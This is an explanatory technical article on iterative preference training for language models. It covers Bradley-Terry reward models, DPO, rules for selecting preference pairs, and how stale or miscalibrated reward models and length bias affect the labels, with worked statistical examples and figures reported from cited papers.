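# Reward model quality in iterative preference training: the effects of stale and miscalibrated reward models

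## How preference training runs in rounds

Iterative preference training fits a language model to human judgment in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the model writes several answers to each of many prompts, a second model scores them, and training then makes the first model more likely to write answers like those that scored high and less likely to write ones like those that scored low. The updated model writes the answers for the next cycle. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids harm.

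Human comparisons cost too much to collect for every answer in every cycle, so developers collect a limited number, fit a *reward model* to them, and use that model to score the rest. Its score predicts which answers people would prefer. When the prediction is wrong, the error becomes part of the training data, and the training step uses it as if it were a correct label.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that for mathematics and much of programming, a developer can check answers against a known result or a test suite, without a learned reward model. Reward models matter for everything else, including advice, essays, summaries and conversation.

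### One round, step by step

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe a full recipe in *RLHF Workflow*, built on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They first trained the model on example instructions and answers (supervised fine-tuning). The result was the first *policy*, the name for the language model being trained. Each round has six steps.

1. Draw a batch of prompts. The recipe used 60,000 in all, 20,000 per round for three rounds.
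2. Sample a group of *rollouts* for each prompt, that is, responses that the current policy writes for use in training. Half came at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. A higher temperature puts more randomness into the choice of words and so more variety into the group.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Pair the best-scored response to each prompt with the worst-scored one and label them *chosen* and *rejected*. If the two are identical, drop the pair. (Other rules for choosing pairs exist, and the choice matters.)
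5. Update the policy on these preference pairs.
6. Start again with the updated policy and fresh prompts.

Training in rounds worked better than training on a fixed set of pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the starting policy had a length-corrected win rate of 10.2%. Training on a fixed set of pairs raised it to 22.5%, while training on fresh pairs for three rounds instead raised it to 31.3%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, because a fixed dataset holds only a small part of what a model could write, and as training changes the policy, its responses move out of that part.

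### From human comparisons to scores

A person who compares two answers reports only which one is better. To get from there to a score, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a number $r$ and makes the probability that people prefer A to B depend on the gap between the two numbers:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

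Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, two points give 88%, and three points give 95%. Adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then fit it to human comparisons. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and dispreferred response $y_l$, the loss is

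$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model puts the preferred response two points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts that response two points behind, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes are penalised most. When people disagree, training moves the gap towards the value that matches their rate of agreement. If three in four prefer A, the best-fitting lead for A is about 1.1 points, which corresponds to a 75% probability that A is preferred. A score gap can therefore show how often people would prefer A, as well as which response is better. In a miscalibrated reward model, the gap does not match that rate.

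The Bradley-Terry model simplifies human preference by putting all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss some of the complexity of human preference, but use it as a workable approximation.

### From preference pairs to a new policy

Scores alone do not settle what the policy should become. If training simply maximised the score, the policy could move towards strange responses that happen to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before preference training:

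$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over responses sampled from the policy $\pi$, of the log ratio of each response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is measured in nats, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty is needed because it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

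Early RLHF systems pursued this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, which needs four models in memory at once. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). The best possible policy under the objective has a known form: the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn that formula round, and the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the extra term cancels, since only gaps count. What remains is a loss on preference pairs with no reward model in it:

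$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The first logarithm measures how far the policy has raised the chosen response's probability above its probability under the reference model, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. Their difference, times $\beta$, replaces the score gap in the reward model's loss, so DPO amounts to fitting a reward model whose scores are computed from the policy's own probability ratios. Training lowers the loss by increasing this difference. It gives the most weight to pairs that these scores still rank in the wrong order, and less weight to a pair as its ranking improves.

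This loss applies the KL penalty through $\beta$ and the reference model, without a separate term. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the probabilities must move before the loss flattens out. Dong and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, a common choice that restrains the model only loosely. Under the ideal solution, if one response's reward is one point higher than another's, its odds over the other are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times what they were under the reference model.

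The DPO loss uses which response won but not the margin, so a pair whose reward model scores barely differ counts as much as one whose scores differ by five points.

Training in several rounds also requires choosing which model to use as the reference. Dong and colleagues kept the starting policy as the reference throughout. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to explain features inside neural networks, ran two rounds and used the model produced by the first as the reference for the second. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) merges the current policy with earlier ones and uses the result as the reference. The choice matters for reward model errors because a reference that moves with the policy limits how far the policy can move in each round, but not its total distance from the start.

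### Who supplies the labels

In the first large-scale examples, the reward model was updated along with the policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic ran what they called online RLHF for about five weeks. Roughly once a week, they deployed their newest policies to crowdworkers, who picked the better of two responses. They then trained new reward models on the old and new comparisons together, and trained new policies against those reward models. To test whether newer comparisons helped, apart from the benefit of having more data, they also trained two policies from equal amounts of comparison data. One used only comparisons of early models' responses, and the other used a mixture that included comparisons of the latest models' responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred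 the second policy. The training prompts also differed because they came from the two datasets, which leaves a little doubt about the cause.

Meta adopted the pattern for its chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions and more than a million human comparisons, collected in weekly batches. Meta says it gathered new comparisons before every round because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's responses change. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds with DPO in place of PPO. People labelled the DPO pairs, while the reward model selected the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses for supervised fine-tuning, so its errors reached the policy through the fine-tuning data.

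Few groups outside the large companies can pay for human labels every week. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the field, calls the retraining cycle effective but expensive and time-consuming. The cheaper option is to keep the reward model fixed while training the policy over several rounds. Dong and colleagues did this with a reward model they had trained on public preference datasets. Xu and colleagues also did it in a 2023 paper, which *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) credits with introducing iterative DPO.

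Yuan and colleagues used the policy itself as the reward model instead of a separate one. The policy, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, wrote four responses to each prompt and then, following a second set of instructions, scored each out of five. The researchers averaged three scores per response, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the process. Over three iterations, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%, and its scores came to agree more closely with human rankings.

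Self-labelling has narrower forms. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the label comes from the probability ratio inside the DPO loss. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which a response's score is its log-probability under the current policy. Training on that score makes likely responses more likely and adds no new information about human preference.

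Recent papers use all the parts of the loop but seldom arrange them the same way. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses one language model for labelling and another for evaluation. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) again finds that iterative DPO outperforms offline DPO, but seeks a substitute because repeatedly generating and labelling responses takes so much computation. *Thomson* (2026) uses DPO on responses from other models to prepare the policy for later reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) replaces DPO with reinforcement learning on the policy's own rollouts, with a fixed open reward model supplying every score. Changing the optimiser in this way does not make training any less dependent on the reward model.

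### Stale and miscalibrated reward models

A reward model is *stale* when its training data came from earlier policies and no longer resembles the current policy's outputs. It is *miscalibrated* when the difference between its scores for two responses does not match how often people prefer the higher-scored one. A reward model can have either problem without the other.

Suppose a developer fits a reward model this week to comparisons of this week's responses. On new pairs from the same policy, the higher-scored response leads by three points, which implies that people should prefer it 95% of the time, but they prefer it only 75% of the time. This reward model is up to date but miscalibrated. Dividing all its scores by 2.7 would correct the gaps without changing which response scores higher.

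Now suppose the developer has kept a reward model from three rounds ago, and the policy has since started producing long structured plans, which were rare in the comparisons used to train that reward model. Its scores for two new responses typically differ by only 0.2, which predicts that people will agree with its preference 55% of the time, and they do. This reward model is stale but perfectly calibrated, and it is almost useless as a source of labels because its preferences are only slightly better than chance.

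In practice the two often occur together. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, a reward model trained on the first policy's outputs has few good responses to learn from, and its scores can drift from human preference in the high range where later policies operate. But lower accuracy on newer responses does not alone prove staleness. Bai and colleagues trained their final reward model on data from three stages of the project, and its accuracy on comparisons from those stages was 74%, 70% and 67%, lowest on the newest and best responses. They attributed the decline to the greater difficulty of telling good responses apart.

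### Does the reward model set the limit?

If two responses differ in a way that doesn't affect their scores, chance decides which one is chosen, and the policy learns nothing from the difference. If the worse response scores higher, the policy learns to write worse responses. Much of this literature therefore starts from the claim that the policy can become only as good as the reward model can recognise. Yuan and colleagues call the frozen reward model a bottleneck. *Llama 2* states that, all else equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model.

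A reward model may not need to be stronger than the policy it helps train, because recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one. Dong and colleagues suspect that reward models usually generalise better than the policies they train. They cite a policy that reached 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2 using labels from a reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) held the reward model constant while varying the training method and how often the weights used for sampling were updated. They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 27.3%. Offline DPO, which used responses sampled once before training, raised the win rate to 53.2%. Online DPO, which sampled responses from the latest policy at every step, raised it to 83.1%, and updating the sampling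 weights only every tenth step still gave 81.6%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average of its group, reached 75.2%. Because the reward model was the same throughout, it can't explain the gap of about 30 points between offline and online DPO. The offline policy had stopped well short of any limit the reward model imposes, but the experiment doesn't show where that limit is or whether the best policy came close to it.

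Prompts and sampling matter too. *Rufus-Air* reports that training on an unfiltered public prompt set damaged other abilities, most visibly coding. The third version of *Llama 2* became worse at rhyming after training only on samples from the previous version. Meta's team fixed this and similar losses by bringing back the best samples from all earlier rounds. A response that the policy never samples cannot be chosen, however high it would have scored. Reward model quality is the limit only if a better reward model would yield a better policy with the same prompts, sampling and optimiser.

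## How a reward model picks the chosen and the rejected response

In iterative DPO, the reward model influences the policy by determining which responses go into the preference pairs and which one in each pair counts as chosen. The developer then discards the scores. If the policy generates $n = 8$ responses to a prompt, there are 28 possible pairs, and a typical recipe keeps one.

Two reward models with quite different scores can produce the same training run if they put the same responses at the top and bottom. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) proves that, with the responses, policy, reference model and $\beta$ fixed, the DPO gradients from two sets of pairs differ by at most a constant times the share of pairs the sets do not have in common. The rule for building pairs from the scores can matter a great deal, though. In one of the paper's experiments, two policies started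 from the same base model and trained on 4,000 pairs each, using the same responses and scoring model but different rules for building pairs. One policy reached 0.311 on the paper's per-draw measure of success and the other 0.134.

### A score with random error in it

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a request to explain how a heat pump works. Each response has a true quality $q$, and the reward model's score is that quality plus an independent error $e$:

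$$s = q + e, \qquad q \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \quad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Zero stands for the policy's average response to this prompt. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this setup as the simplest model of optimizing an imperfect measure, in which selecting for high scores selects partly for quality and partly for error.

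If two of the eight responses are picked at random and the higher-scored one is labelled chosen, the label is wrong only when the errors favour the worse response by more than the difference in quality. The errors favour the worse response half the time. The error gap and the quality gap have the same distribution, so the error gap is also the larger of the two half the time, regardless of which response it favours. Therefore 25% of the labels are wrong and 75% are right. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives a general formula for this accuracy, which also gives 75% when quality and error have equal variance.

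Now pair the highest-scored response with the lowest. According to Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, a table used in quality control, the highest and lowest of eight normal draws lie 2.847 standard deviations apart on average. Multiplied by 1.41, that is a score gap of 4.03 points. To find how much of the gap is quality, use the formula that Gao and colleagues give for the expected quality behind a given score, which here reduces to

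$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

On average, then, a score gap of 4.03 contains a quality gap of 2.01. The actual quality gap varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1, because each response's quality still has a variance of one half once its score is known. For a score gap $g$, the label is right with probability $\Phi(g/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of exactly 4.03 gives 98%. But the gap varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of $0.820 \times 1.41 = 1.16$, and small gaps cost more accuracy than large ones add. Treating the gap as roughly normal, the average is

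$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.01}{\sqrt{1 + 0.58^2}}\right) = \Phi(1.74) \approx 0.96$$

So the same reward model that labels random pairs with 75% accuracy labels best-against-worst pairs with 96% accuracy.

The top response scores 2.01 points above average, which by symmetry is half the range. Its expected quality is only half that, about 1.0 above average. The rest is error, since a response usually comes first out of eight by being both good and lucky in its scoring. A perfect scorer would have found a response 1.42 better than average.

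The same calculation for other numbers of responses gives:

| Responses per prompt | Top response's lead over average, by score | Its lead in true quality | Best-against-worst labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 92% |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 96% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 99% |
| 32 | 2.93 | 1.46 | over 99% |

Sampling more responses makes the labels more accurate and the chosen response better, but half of the top response's lead is error in every row. Only a better reward model would reduce that share. If the error variance were a quarter of the quality variance, random-pair accuracy would be 85% and four fifths of the lead would come from quality. If it were three times the quality variance, accuracy would be 67% and a quarter of the lead would come from quality.

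DPO doesn't use the size of the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, so inflating it does no direct harm. But the policy does learn from the text of the chosen response, including whatever made its score too high. If the cause differs randomly from prompt to prompt, the policy has no shared pattern to learn, and the errors mostly cancel out over the 20,000 prompts of a round like Dong and colleagues'.

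### Rules for choosing the pair

The usual rule is to choose the highest-scoring response and reject the lowest-scoring one, as both Dong and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues did. This takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to generate and score a full set of responses to get a single pair. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by varying the number of responses. After each new response, the method estimates how much another is likely to raise the best score so far, and stops when the expected gain no longer justifies the extra computation. When the aim was to pick one good answer, this reduced sampling by up to 80% with little loss of quality, and *BEACON* proposes the same method for building preference pairs.

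A developer can also draw pairs at random and then label them. In the worked example this lowers accuracy from 96% to 75%, but it requires less labelling, because the judge compares only the drawn pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared random draws in online DPO with active preference learning, which first selects pairs about which the policy is uncertain, then keeps those with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from the policy's own probability ratios. With the same labelling budget in each iteration, active preference learning had trouble beating a uniform random draw.

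A minimum score gap removes the pairs with the least reliable labels. In the worked example, the score gap between two random responses has a standard deviation of 2. Requiring a gap of at least two points keeps 32% of random pairs and raises accuracy from 75% to 92%. Requiring four points raises it to 99% but keeps only 5%. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small language models to transcribe documents, scores transcriptions out of 1,000 and keeps a pair if the better one scores at least 900 and leads by at least 200, with no upper limit on the gap. A minimum gap depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, unlike pairing the best response with the worst. If a reward model doubled every gap, the best-against-worst pairs would stay the same, but many more pairs would pass a fixed threshold.

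Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the pairs with the *smallest* gaps in implicit reward, measured with a model that has already been through preference training. They argue that training on a pair this model already separates easily adds little, while a pair with a gap near zero produces a large gradient. Across four datasets, training on a tenth of the pairs, selected this way, produced better models than training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of comparisons.

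Their argument assumes that the labels are right. The ranking starts from the most negative gap, so it first keeps pairs where the aligned model disagrees with the label. Such a pair is hard and useful if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, the rule selects a mistake and gives it a larger share of the training data. This makes the rule risky for random pairs labelled by a reward model that is right 75% of the time.

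The advice to keep pairs with large gaps and the advice to keep pairs with small ones conflict less than they appear to, because the gaps are measured differently. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the gap in a reward model's scores and the gap in implicit reward. Pairs with large implicit gaps ranged widely on the reward model's scale, and for some of them the reward model strongly preferred the other response. The implicit gaps of a one-billion-parameter model and a three-billion-parameter model agreed closely. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two gaps. It favours pairs that the reward model separates widely but the policy does not yet, because their labels are confident and the policy can still learn from them. Training on these pairs gave better results than training on pairs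 selected by either gap alone, across several base models and loss functions.

A large score gap from one reward model is weaker evidence than it looks, however. *Less is More* also built pairs with the largest score gaps according to one strong reward model, then rescored them with another that did about equally well on a standard benchmark. Many of the pairs had only small gaps under the second model. The worked example predicts some of this shrinkage. The average gap in its best-against-worst pairs is 4.03 under the first scorer, but would be 2.01 under a second scorer with independent errors.

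### Finding the sweet spot

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that sampling more responses per prompt did not steadily improve models trained on best-against-worst pairs, and sometimes made them worse. The worked example implies steady improvement, so it does not fully describe real reward models. They used four starting models, two built on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B. For each prompt they sampled between 5 and 200 responses, scored them with an open reward model called ArmoRM, trained on the best-against-worst pairs with DPO, and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the win rate was 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and, in a later run, 42.0% with 400.

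To find out which end of the ranking caused the problem, they marked seven positions in each prompt's scores: the highest, the lowest, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below it. This gives 21 possible pairings with the higher-scored response as chosen. They trained each of the four models on every pairing, using 200 responses per prompt, which produced 84 policies. In most cases the best pairing was a chosen response near $\mu + 2\sigma$ and a rejected one near $\mu - 2\sigma$. With that pairing, the instruction-tuned Llama model reached 48.2%, three points higher than when it was trained on the best and worst of five responses. Pairing a chosen response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with a rejected one at $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.6%. Every policy was at least as good as the model it started from.

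A repeat with 400 responses per prompt shows the pattern most clearly. These are the length-corrected win rates for the instruction-tuned Llama model, which began at 23.8%:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: near $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Near $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
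| Near $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

The results of Xiao and colleagues support a looser rule than their claim that the $\mu - 2\sigma$ position is crucial. When the highest-scored response is chosen, rejecting an average response works almost as well as rejecting one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ (48.2% against 49.1%). The large losses come from rejecting the lowest-scored response or a high-scoring one.

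The paper's practical recipe supports the same conclusion. It rejects the lowest-scored of five random responses, as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, and chooses the highest-scored of all $n$. This works even though the lowest of five normal draws is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, not two. As $n$ rose from 5 to 200, performance improved for all four models, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama model after 100. In the terms of the worked example, going from 5 to 50 responses nearly doubles the chosen response's expected quality lead, from 0.82 to 1.59, and leaves the rejected response's expected quality unchanged.

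The gain over the ordinary method is less certain. Xiao and colleagues compare their 49.1% length-corrected win rate, from 400 responses per prompt, with the 42.0% from pairing the best of the same 400 with the worst. But an earlier paper reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five responses per prompt. Xiao and colleagues used 80 times as many responses to score about one point higher, or just under three points higher without the length correction.

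Xiao and colleagues propose that the lowest-scored response makes a poor reject because the loss saturates. As $n$ grows, the gap between the highest and lowest scores widens until the pair carries almost no learning signal. Their formula puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which does not contain them, so it explains the result only if the pairs with the widest score gaps are also the easiest for the policy to tell apart. Their training curves suggest that they are. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked, but not the best policy. Broken responses may also contribute. Wan and colleagues treat reward scores as roughly normal but filter out extreme low values, because real scores can have a long tail at the bottom. If the lowest of 400 responses is often garbled or cut off, the policy can lower the loss by avoiding faults it rarely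 produces. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, because with 400 responses, the lowest-scored one in the worked example would be worse than the highest almost every time.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, removed label error. They trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming and mathematics, always with a stronger model's verified answer as chosen and a verified failure as rejected, and varied only which model had produced the failure. At every size, failures from smaller models trained better policies than the policy's own failures. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average success rate on programming problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when they replaced its own failures with a one-billion-parameter model's. They think a capable policy's failures are often near misses that share most of their content with the correct answer and so provide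 little contrast. That fits the poor results Xiao and colleagues got from rejecting responses at $\mu + \sigma$. Because all of these labels were correct, it also means that better labels would not fix every weak pair.

### When the error follows a feature

The only change to the example of the eight heat pump explanations is that the reward model's error is now a bonus for length instead of random. The error $e$ is the response's length, measured in standard deviations from the average. We assume that length is unrelated to quality and that one standard deviation is 100 words.

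Random pairs still get the right label 75% of the time, and best-against-worst pairs 96% of the time. The top response still scores 2.01 above average and is still 1.0 better, but now it is also 100 words longer than average, and the rejected response is 100 words shorter. Because quality and length enter the score in the same way, the chosen response is the longer one in 96% of best-against-worst pairs, as often as it is the better one. Unlike random error, which differed from prompt to prompt, this error favors longer responses on every prompt, so the policy cannot learn from the labels whether to write better explanations or longer ones.

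Taking more samples widens the difference in length. The chosen response is on average about 200 words longer than the rejected one with 8 responses per prompt, and about 290 words longer with 32. The difference grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates the classical result that the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws stays below $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ and approaches it as $N$ grows. Quality rises at the same rate in this example, so a developer who looked only at label accuracy would see only improvement from the extra samples.

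That balance depends on both quantities being normal. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how different kinds of error affect the top-scored response when quality has an upper limit. With normal error, drawing more samples keeps improving the expected quality of the top-scored response. With Laplace error, which produces more extreme values, the improvement levels off. If extreme errors are more common still, expected quality rises at first and then falls back towards that of an average response, because a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. Response lengths could follow this pattern if a policy occasionally writes an extremely long response. If the error is largest for bad responses, even normal error can make the top-scored response worse than a random pick. In one simulation, this kind of error made extra sampling harmful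 even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Gui and colleagues found few such failures in practice. They checked 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and detected failures at the top of the ranking only in code generation. However, their tasks have answers that a program can check, so the results don't cover advice and essays, where developers most need a reward model.

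Length bias has more than one source. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model whose training data contains only cases where longer answers are better, so it keeps favouring length past the point where length helps. They also describe one that learns to use length because informative answers tend to be long, although adding words does not add information. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* suggests that the bias may come from the human labels, since annotators tend to prefer longer answers. In that paper, when the policy's implicit reward was used to build pairs, the chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected ones. Subtracting a penalty proportional to length from each score brought the difference to −21. Such a penalty corrects only a bias that someone has already noticed and can measure, and it also removes some of the quality signal if longer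 answers are better for some prompts. Without a penalty, the bias can build up over rounds. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a policy trained without one wrote responses about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round.

### What the labels leave out

Because DPO ignores the margin, it treats near-ties the same as clear wins. In the worked example, 8% of random pairs have a score gap below 0.2, and their labels are little better than chance. Gao and colleagues met the same problem when they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels carried none of the large model's uncertainty. The reward models trained on these labels were miscalibrated, and the researchers had to rescale the scores. They had also tried drawing each label at random according to the large model's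 confidence, but the results were noisier. Some variants of the DPO loss allow for a share of wrong labels.

A minimum score gap removes pairs with similar scores, but it can still let through pairs of nearly equal quality. Suppose the eight explanations are almost equally good, with a standard deviation in quality of 0.1 instead of 1, and the random error is unchanged. The highest and lowest scores are still about 2.9 points apart on average, so most of these pairs would pass a two-point threshold, but the labels would be right only 58% of the time. This example probably overstates the problem, because real reward models tend to give similar responses similar scores, so their errors are not fully independent. Even so, on easy prompts, where the policy answers well every time, much of the gap between the highest and lowest scores can be error.

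Pairs also don't record how good the responses are in absolute terms. If the policy misunderstands heat pumps and all eight explanations are wrong, the rule still labels the least bad one as chosen, and DPO makes it more likely relative to the rejected one. If all eight are excellent, one is still labeled as rejected. The 800-point floor in *DharmaOCR* guards against the first case, but only because a score of 800 means roughly the same thing for every document. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model are comparable only within a prompt, so a fixed floor would not reliably exclude bad responses.

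## What miscalibrated scores do to preference training

A two-point lead predicts that 88% of people will prefer the higher-scored response, and a developer can check such predictions against human comparisons. To check many at once, the developer groups pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with how often people agreed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average mismatch across the groups, weighted by the number of pairs in each:

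$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{predicted}_b - \text{observed}_b\,\big|$$

Preference data needs some care here, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out. Each record names a preferred response, and a developer who asks how often that response won will get 100% in every group, whatever the reward model predicted. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by entering every pair twice, once in each order. Asking how often people prefer the higher-scored response comes to the same thing. Suppose 1,000 pairs fall into three groups:

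| Pairs | Score gap | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement | Prediction after halving all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 62% | 58% | 56% |
| 400 | 2 | 88% | 75% | 73% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 88% | 88% |

This reward model is overconfident in every group, and its ECE is 8.8 percentage points. Calibration depends on how far apart the scores are, and halving them lowers the ECE to 1.6 points. Ranking accuracy stays at 71% because it depends only on which score is higher. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on people's everyday conversations with chatbots. It fits a similar correction with two adjustable numbers, called Platt scaling, and reports an ECE below 3%.

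### Calibration without accuracy

A low ECE alone doesn't make a reward model useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a predictor which always returns the average success rate has an ECE of zero. For preference pairs entered in both orders, that average is 50%, so a reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly calibrated but can't label any pair. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, penalises such a model. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, adding more noise to the training labels even lowered the reward model's calibration error, presumably because the noise shrank score gaps that had been too wide.

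Among real reward models, accuracy and calibration usually go together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compared three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench, a standard test set. Their accuracies were 70%, 81% and 91%, and their calibration errors were 27%, 11% and 5%, respectively. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined reward models on the newer RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four candidate responses. They converted the scores into each response's probability of being the best and found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and benchmark score. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. They suggest that confidence is a less reliable guide to correctness in these categories because one small slip can make a whole answer wrong.

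A calibration figure also applies only to the kind of pairs the developer measured it on. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when a Bradley-Terry model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which policy wrote the responses. A reward can still stay calibrated as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers and checked the reward against the answer key on all 25,600 sampled responses. The calibrated reward had an ECE of 0.074 on these responses, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model, but the run lasted only 100 steps.

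### Where the size of the gap matters

Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on the trained policy to future work. When each preference pair simply sets a prompt's highest-scored response against its lowest-scored one, overconfidence alone does no harm, because any increasing rescaling of the prompt's scores leaves the pairs unchanged.

Miscalibration does harm filtering by a minimum score gap. A developer who sets a two-point threshold expects people to agree with at least 88% of the labels that pass. In the table above, people agreed with only 75% of the labels at that gap, so about twice as many were wrong as the developer would expect. The filter still helps because agreement rises with the gap, but the developer has to use human comparisons to find the right threshold.

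Soft labels depend on calibration more directly. The developer uses the reward model's predicted probability $p$ as the label instead of marking one response as chosen outright. The loss is then $p$ times the DPO loss for the pair as labelled, plus $1-p$ times the loss for the pair reversed. It is lowest when the policy's implicit reward gap equals the reward model's score gap. If the reward model scores a response three points above the other, but only 75% of people prefer it, training pushes the policy toward a gap of 3 when the correct gap is 1.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds of that response over the other by $e^{30}$ instead of $e^{11}$.

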